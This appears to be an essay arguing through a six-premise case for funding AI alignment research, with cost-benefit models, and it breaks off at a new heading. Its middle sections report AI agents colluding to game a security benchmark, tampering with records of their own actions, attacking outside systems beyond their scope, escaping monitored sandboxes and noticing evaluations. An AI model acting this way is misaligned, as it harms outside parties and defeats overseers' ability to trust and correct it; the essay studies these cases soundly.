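# The moral case for funding AI alignment research, and the objections to it

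## What alignment research is and how the argument for it runs

An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour fit what humans intend or value. Alignment research is research mainly intended to make AI systems aligned or to find out whether they are. Governments, charities and AI companies all fund some of it. The moral case for more funding begins with the likely power of future AI systems and ends with a claim about budgets, and people dispute nearly every step in between.

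### Two senses of alignment

"Intend or value" covers two things. A system is aligned with intent when it does what its developer or operator means it to do. It is aligned with human values when it acts in ways that are good for people generally, including people who never use it.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, where it also serves the other people it affects. In one of its examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network. The model works, but Mark finds out that it is sharply increasing political polarisation and changes nothing. The system is directly aligned, because it does what Mark wants, but it harms everyone else. Better engineering will not remove that harm, because Mark is not asking the engineers for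 anything different.

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, offers a deliberately narrow definition: an aligned AI is one that is trying to do what its operator wants. The definition concerns only the system's motive, not its knowledge or skill. If a system buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator prefers them to oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, because nobody can say exactly what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. One cannot just read a system's aims off the objective that its training rewarded. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, for example, but most humans are plainly not trying to reproduce as much as possible.

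Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into how OpenAI's agents recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope of its work, but that the task was impossible, its peers were doing it, and they should continue. Unlike in the apples example, the system had the right information about its operators' intent and acted against that intent anyway.

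Großmann also warns against reading misalignment off bad results. Imagine that an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that transformers later did severe harm. Judged by consequences, the system was misaligned all along, though it did what everyone at the time wanted. If any harm can count as misalignment after the fact, the word explains nothing. The remedy is to fix the target first, whether that is an instruction, an intention or some set of values, and then test the system against it. (Whose values should go into the target is a separate quarrel, and a long one.)

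### What counts as alignment research

Capability research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. It accounts for most of the AI industry's research spending. Alignment research also differs from the repair of product faults. If a company's chatbot invents refund rules, customers will complain until the company fixes it. Basic research develops general methods and understanding that would still be useful after this year's products are gone.

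The label "alignment" does not match these distinctions well. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three uses of it in the machine-learning literature: reliable performance of tasks, avoidance of harmful social trends, and avoidance of a takeover by AI systems that pursue goals contrary to human interests. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions, its researchers followed the first use, writing that models producing untruthful or unhelpful text were "not aligned with their users". These aims can conflict. Getting a model to state fewer falsehoods makes it more reliable but also more competent, and somebody worried about takeover may object for that reason. So a donor learns rather little from a budget line marked "alignment" without knowing which use is meant.

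Some current grants show what the basic end looks like. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes alignment research as asking how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Three of its projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden agendas.
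- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is what changes when a designer can make an agent deliberately forget, an option nobody has with human employees.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. With today's optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions the training will settle on. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, and they want to see whether that lets them steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

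None of these projects repairs a product. The Stanford project does show how close alignment research can come to capability research, because the team will also test whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, companies will have a reason to use it that is unrelated to safety. This is why the definitions classify research by its main purpose. A stricter funder can also consider its effects. Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals, wanted work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general".

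### The argument in six premises

Laid out in order, the case for dedicated funding runs like this:

1. AI systems will have great influence over people's lives and over the future.
2. Those systems may not share human values unless someone works to bring that about.
3. If they do not, the result could be morally very bad.
4. Research can lower the chance of that result.
5. Too little of this research will happen without dedicated support.
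6. Capability research should not have first claim on the same money, researchers and computing power.

Therefore alignment research deserves funding of its own.

Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 are factual, though most are forecasts and the evidence on them is patchy. The words "too little" in premise 5 presuppose a standard, since a company may fund as much research as suits its shareholders and still fund far less than would suit everyone else. Premise 3 is a moral claim that depends partly on facts. How many people a failure would kill or disempower is a factual question, but how much weight to give, for example, to people who would then never be born is a moral one. Premise 6 is a moral claim about priorities that relies on factual estimates of what each kind of research would achieve.

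People disagree with the argument at different premises. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology, with ordinary effects, rejects premise 1. Someone else may accept the first four but reject the fifth, believing that uncontrollable systems do not sell and companies will therefore pay for all the alignment research worth having. Someone who rejects only the sixth can still support an alignment budget, but not one that comes at the expense of capability work.

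Premise 4 is only that research can lower the relevant probability, not that it can solve alignment once and for all, and this makes it easier to defend. Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, partly because checking even simple properties of neural networks is computationally intractable in the worst case. That is a serious objection to the stronger claim, but it is compatible with premise 4. Großmann also regards technical alignment as an important form of risk control, to be used alongside political and institutional measures.

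Premise 2 also has a complication. Much alignment research aims to make a system do what its operator intends, and such a system shares human values only to the extent that the operator does. Mark's recommendation model would count as aligned in this sense. To conclude that success in this research would lead to a good outcome for people generally, the argument must also assume that operators mean well or that laws and institutions restrain them.

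### Where the argument came from

The core of premise 2 is older than the field. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing, so being able to switch one off is of little use if its owner learns too late that it should stop. In his examples, a bottle factory set to maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that can't be sold, and a machine that learned strategy from a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that where people cannot intervene, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire. He ends by rejecting the assumption that using new powers faster is always better, an early hint of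 premise 6.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the strongest version of premise 1. A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but did not argue for delay. The abstract opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so an early source of the argument is in tension with its last premise. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, separated what a system can do from what it will do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that anyone should expect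 giant cheesecakes. Predictions of certain doom and of certain cures for disease both leave out motive, and Yudkowsky saw the task as choosing which motives to build, which turned a warning into a research problem. The attempt could fail technically, if the system does not work as its makers think, or philosophically, if they succeed in building the wrong thing. These failures correspond roughly to the two senses of alignment. Yudkowsky also reported finding no major existing works to cite as of January 2006, and feared that the tools would not be ready when strong AI became possible, which is the starting point for premise 5.

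Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) placed alignment within a wider problem, which Bostrom called control. As Korinek and Balwit note, Bostrom treated giving a machine the right values as one element of control, alongside others such as limiting what the machine can do. A donor might therefore prefer to fund better containment instead of alignment research. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) observed that AI research had focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose, and called for more work on making systems do what people want. More than 8,000 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind. Their support made the argument respectable within AI research, but they committed themselves to less than premise 6, because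 they asked for research "not only" on capability and did not say whether the other work should come first. The accompanying agenda of the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), named concrete problems, including how to tell whether a system that meets its specification is the system anyone wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can follow that instruction by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

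### Expected value and marginal value

Premises 2 and 3 are only about what may or could happen, so a sceptic will ask why a mere possibility justifies funding. Russell and colleagues answered a similar objection in 2015, when the doubt was whether AI with human-like breadth would arrive at all. They argued that, as with home insurance, the probability need only be non-negligible, not high, to justify a modest investment.

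The tool behind that answer is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. A house worth £300,000 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year carries an expected loss of £300. (Homeowners willingly pay an insurer more than that, because losing everything hurts more than the sum suggests. A donor who feels the same way about humanity has a reason to spend more than the expected loss alone would support.)

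Expected value measures how much a risk matters, but not how much the next grant would reduce it. That depends on marginal value, which is the good done by the next unit of money or labour, as distinct from the average good done per unit. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI disaster would kill one million people and has a 2% chance of happening if no alignment research is done.

| Spending on alignment research | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented by the latest £10m |
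|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 2.0% | 20,000 | – |
| £10m | 1.5% | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| £20m | 1.4% | 14,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose a vaccination programme would prevent 2,000 expected deaths with £10m. A donor who arrives after the first £10m has been spent on alignment research can fund only the work in the last row, and should pay for vaccines instead. Alignment research prevents more expected deaths on average, 3,000 per £10m over the whole £20m, but that average includes the very productive first £10m. If nobody has spent anything yet, the same donor should fund alignment research, though the disaster is equally terrible in both cases.

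UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round of its alignment fund, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The value of additional money depends on how good the next project on the shortlist is and whether someone else would have funded it anyway. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's contribution to the same fund doesn't create a new programme but increases the number of already-vetted projects the round can support.

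## Why AI systems might not share human values by default

Premise 2 of the argument for funding is that AI systems may not share human values unless someone works to make them do so. The case for this premise is mostly an account of how a system could know what people want without acting on it. That account is needed because the premise is easy to doubt when current models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and any machine capable of running a company will know that people do not want to be poisoned.

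### Intelligence does not settle goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom named the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends. For example, a chess program picks moves that raise a number measuring how good its position is. If a programmer flips the sign of that number, the program will look for ways to lose with the same skill.

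The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it does not imply that most AI systems will have bad goals. But it does undermine the hope that a clever enough machine will work out what is right and then do it. Some philosophers still hold that hope. On one Kantian view, a fully rational agent recognises moral reasons, and recognising them is enough to motivate it to act.

Müller and Cannon (2022), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The word refers to general intelligence of the human kind in the prediction that machines will outstrip people, but only to skill at finding ways to achieve a goal in the claim that such machines could have any goal. A generally intelligent agent could also reflect on its goals, and might drop a stupid one. This is a fair point, but people reconsider their goals in light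 of other things they already care about. A machine would have to start from something too, so we can't predict from its ability to reflect alone which goals it would end up with.

### Different goals, similar means

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that systems with very different goals would have reasons to do some of the same things, such as gathering resources and resisting being switched off. A machine can neither fetch coffee nor cure malaria while it is off, so either goal would give it a reason to stay on. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence.

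Suppose a system can either let its operator switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are given random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so the system does best by staying on in three cases out of four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, that would rise to 99 cases out of 100. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, in a certain class of environments, most possible goals favour keeping options open.

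Nobody picks a system's goals at random, though. If a developer rewards a system for stopping when asked, the system's goals place a high value on being switched off, and the counting argument gives no reason to expect resistance. The theorem also applies to ideal decision-makers, which trained networks are not. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that results like this one fall well short of establishing that real systems would try to disempower people.

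Other philosophers accept the assumption of random goals but draw weaker conclusions than Bostrom did. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to argue that an agent with random goals would lean towards keeping its present desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. Gallow finds no general lean towards self-preservation or gathering resources, and concludes that the result gives Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe weak support at best. Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot say which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case people worry about most.

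Premise 2 can hold even if most of this is right. It requires only that systems may act against human values, which they could do without seeking power. Instrumental convergence matters more to premise 3, because it bears on how far a system would go in pursuing the wrong goal.

### How training can reward the wrong thing

Developers train a modern AI model by having it attempt many tasks, grading the attempts, and adjusting the model so that whatever led to high grades becomes more likely. They do not write goals into it directly. The grade measures a proxy, something easy to check that usually accompanies what the developer wants. Wiener's bottle factory and the vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt were imagined cases of a proxy going wrong, but ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in computer security, provides a real case.

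Each ExploitGym task gives an AI agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks the agent to exploit it. An agent that succeeds can retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag, which the automated scorer checks for. The testers want to know whether the agent can exploit the weakness, and the flag is a good proxy for that as long as there is no other practical way to get it.

Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Suppose three in ten were. An agent that solves every solvable task and honestly reports the other three as impossible scores seven, while an agent that obtains flags by any means available scores ten. Someone who sees only the scores will prefer the second agent, and a training process that rewards the scores will produce more agents like it.

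In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what followed. The three, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

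OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Within hours they had a general method for producing flags without exploiting anything, which would have been enough to pass OpenAI's version of the test. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, partly by tampering with records of their own actions, although OpenAI had never switched that check on. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as out of scope and unethical.

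The agents sought access to more systems and tried to hide evidence in order to pass a test, roughly as believers in instrumental convergence would predict. Their behavior fits less well with the prediction of self-preservation. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. Agents who were recruiting looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always said they tampered with transcripts to fool the automated scorer, never to fool people.

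Training on flawed proxies may have produced this behaviour, but that is a plausible guess the investigators could not test. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, and none was about how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity. An experiment by Anthropic gives the guess some support. Its researchers trained a model on real coding tasks of the kind used to develop Claude, the company's AI model, in a way that led it to learn to cheat on them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model then also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so.

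### What Claude did during tests

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents of its own, which involved four versions of Claude and seven test runs. In each run, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. Claude then broke into outsiders' systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

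This could be an honest mistake, like that of Christiano's apple-buying system. Anthropic said something close to that in July, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. It has since withdrawn the claim and now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the preceding context were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

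Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. Such behaviour is very rare across everything the models did, but not in tests that invite it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, concerns an exercise in which the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

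The problem extends beyond two companies. *Frontier Risk Report*, an early 2026 METR pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented dozens more incidents, according to The Decoder.

### The case that alignment comes by default

An AI system that ignores what its users want is a bad product, so companies have a commercial reason to align their systems with their customers' intentions, whether or not they care about humanity. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and a co-author of the theorem about keeping options open, drew an optimistic conclusion from this in a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts. Shah put the chance that misalignment would lead to an existential catastrophe at about 10% if people concerned about the far future made no special effort to prevent it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential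 or of its power over its future. Shah expected AI to develop gradually, so that failures would show up while still small and researchers would fix them.

That estimate predates every system involved in the 2026 incidents. It also applies to a world where companies do a good deal of alignment research for their own reasons, not one where nobody does any. Someone who accepts it still has reason to fund more research, just as few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, even if the airline had a commercial interest in landing it safely.

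Still, events in 2026 have partly followed the course Shah expected. The failures came to light before they did great damage, and the companies responded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a human. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement, but the problem still needs work. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is hard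 to know what they would do to real targets.

Belrose and Pope (2023) argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* that developers have far better tools for shaping an AI's values than parents and teachers have for shaping a child's. Parents and teachers can only talk to a child, reward it or punish it, yet most children grow up with roughly decent values. Developers can read and change every number inside a network, and training adjusts those numbers directly towards the behaviour they reward. The text that models learn from is also full of human moral judgements, so Belrose and Pope expect a model to pick up human values early, before it is capable of elaborate deception. They put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%.

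If they are right, Christiano's comparison with evolution is a poor guide to AI. Evolution could shape brains only indirectly, by changing the genes they grew from, whereas a developer adjusts the artificial brain itself.

Some experimental results support their view. In Anthropic's experiment with the model that learned to cheat, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate. It has also reported substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail.

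But researchers can read every number in a network without understanding what the numbers do, and Anthropic's researchers looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning without finding a single root cause. The OpenAI agents are a harder problem for Belrose and Pope. The agents had evidently learned enough about human values to recognise that the attack was wrong, but they lacked a strong enough disposition to act on that knowledge when a passing score seemed to depend on ignoring it. Early exposure to human moral judgements does not guarantee that disposition.

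This optimism also conflicts less with premise 2 than it appears to. The experimental successes came from people who diagnosed a fault and designed training to remove it. If models are easy to shape, alignment research should produce good results for little money, but someone still has to do it. An optimist can argue against extra funding more effectively by attacking premise 5 and saying that companies will do enough of this work without help.

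### Whether people will keep noticing the failures

Shah's argument, and to a lesser extent Belrose and Pope's, depends on people catching misbehaviour while it is still small. So far they have often caught it by reading models' written reasoning and by having other AI systems monitor what the models do. Both methods are getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute on 2 December, tracked the properties of models that make oversight possible and found many of them declining, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

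凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives detailed figures from a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models had been about 6 minutes. Models that need to write down less of their working leave less for a monitor to read.

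Another test told models to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of its total across the test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an undetected escape. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and they measured what it could do when told to escape, not what it would choose to do. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

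OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It found that base models that predict text more accurately, before any further training, are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Later training can make models better at controlling what they do write. The paper calls these measures imperfect.

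If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior in the test cannot establish that it will behave as well elsewhere. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, similarly complains that with published alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

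This makes it hard to infer much about future systems from the 2026 incidents. The agents were pursuing test scores and assigned tasks, and nobody found them trying to gain power for its own sake. The incidents do show that a capable system can recognise a limit its operators would want it to respect and go past it anyway, and that many such systems can make one another worse. A stronger system with the same faults could do far more damage. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, infers from this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow development down. But it is uncertain whether stronger systems will have the same faults. The newer Claude models did better in the simulated replication, and the companies now know what to look for.

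In its *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in the previous edition. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the low rating was probably right. They reviewed only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

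Their agreement was limited. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also considered the evidence far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If they are right, the risk is low mainly because of a limit on capability that Anthropic and its competitors are spending heavily to remove.

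## The case from the interests of people alive today

Premise 3 is that misaligned AI could be morally very bad. The least demanding defence of this premise is based only on the interests of people alive today, for whom an AI disaster is one more possible cause of death, like a car crash or dirty air. Governments already spend money to make such deaths slightly less likely, and use rules to decide how much. Applied to AI, those rules can justify large budgets even if the chance of disaster is small.

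### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount that people or governments spend on small reductions in risk, per death prevented. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their chance of dying next year by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life for this group is therefore $10 million. This figure does not measure what a particular person's life is worth, or what people would pay to escape certain death.

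Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by surveying people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they accept for a dangerous job. The 26 estimates that EPA (2024) relies on range from $1.3 million to $30 million, with a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, and the underlying studies date from 1974 to 1991. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives a current figure of $14.2 million.

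If research lowers the chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%, expected deaths among the 340 million people in the United States fall by 340,000. At a round figure of $10 million per death averted, that reduction is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per person.

The answer depends on two guesses: how likely the disaster is without the research, and how much of that risk the research removes.

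| Chance of disaster without the research | Research removes 10% of the risk | Research removes 1% | Research removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $34 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $340 billion |
| 1% | $3.4 trillion | $340 billion | $34 billion |
| 0.1% | $340 billion | $34 billion | $3.4 billion |

Even the smallest of these benefits would exceed the cost of a substantial research programme. Counting American lives alone, a $10 billion programme would break even if it lowered the chance of disaster by about 3 in a million. The largest benefit is suspect because it comes to $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per head, and economists derived the value of a statistical life from far smaller risks.

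### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this kind of test to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these risks come to about 1.85% per decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

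Shulman and Thornley estimate that the package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They first calculate the benefit using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They value a life at only $7 million, assume that the government pays everything at the start of the decade and gets all the benefit at the end, and discount that benefit by 7% a year. The benefit still comes to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are alive now, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is enough on its own to cover the cost. With less pessimistic inputs, including a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

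However, at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs would go to AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest would go to biosecurity. The package could therefore pass the test even if the AI work were useless. Still, on the same cautious figures, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 15 in a million.

The biosecurity spending also has better evidence behind it. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Measures that cut the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. This estimate relies on the record of past pandemics, whereas a similar estimate for AI would require guessing the odds of something unprecedented.

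Shulman and Thornley explicitly say that this argument supports less than longtermists might want. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a central moral priority today. A government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject measures whose costs to people alive today exceed their benefits to those people. It would see little value in refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because refuges would save hardly anyone now alive. It would also put more of its money into preventing nuclear war, which could kill billions without ending humanity.

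Shulman and Thornley think governments should stop there anyway, partly because voters would not accept heavy sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They also expect the difference in safety to be small, because the best measures, including AI safety research, pass the ordinary test, and each further measure has less risk left to reduce. If the risk of a pandemic is 1% and two measures each halve it at a different stage, the first removes half a percentage point and the second a quarter. A government could still build refuges if its citizens cared enough to pay for them. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. The claim that little safety would be lost is plausible, but it rests on a rough ranking of measures that Shulman and Thornley call provisional.

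### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of the economy should go to reducing that risk. Jones starts with COVID-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of people and led Americans to give up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might make sense, although Jones doubts that 4% was the right amount.

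In the model, a typical person divides an income *y* between ordinary consumption and an amount *x* for reducing the risk. After a period of *T* years, a one-off disaster kills everyone with probability δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u* is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it for the wait. The best *x* is the one at which giving up another dollar of consumption hurts exactly as much as the extra chance of survival is worth. Money reduces the risk along a curve:

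δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, the share that money could ever remove is φ, and α sets how quickly money removes it.

Jones's baseline has a 1% risk, half of it removable, and a ten-year wait. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The model's answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

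| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The disaster is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| Future people count too, in numbers equal to the present population | 29.5 |

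More effective research does not always justify a bigger budget. If research is so effective that spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the optimal budget falls because less money is needed.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%. Even 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Stanford's business school that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026).

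These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 each. In the baseline, that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost. The equations in the March 2025 version appear to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If the full cost is counted, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollars would return only about 40 cents each. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a return of about 30 cents on the dollar. The best level would also be zero in many more of the simulations.

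Only the paper's simplest argument is sound. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Whether research is worth funding then depends on how much risk it removes per dollar, and Jones had no data on that. The baseline figure is an assumption about the effect of spending $31 trillion, which nobody proposes, and it is a poor guide to what the next few billion dollars would achieve. Spending 1% of GDP for a decade would cost about $3.1 trillion, so it would have to cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is nearly a tenth of a 1% risk, which is a large reduction to expect, but a smaller budget would need a proportionately smaller reduction.

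Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an existential risk of only about 1%. However, that figure is for eliminating the risk, which no research programme can guarantee.

### Guessing the odds

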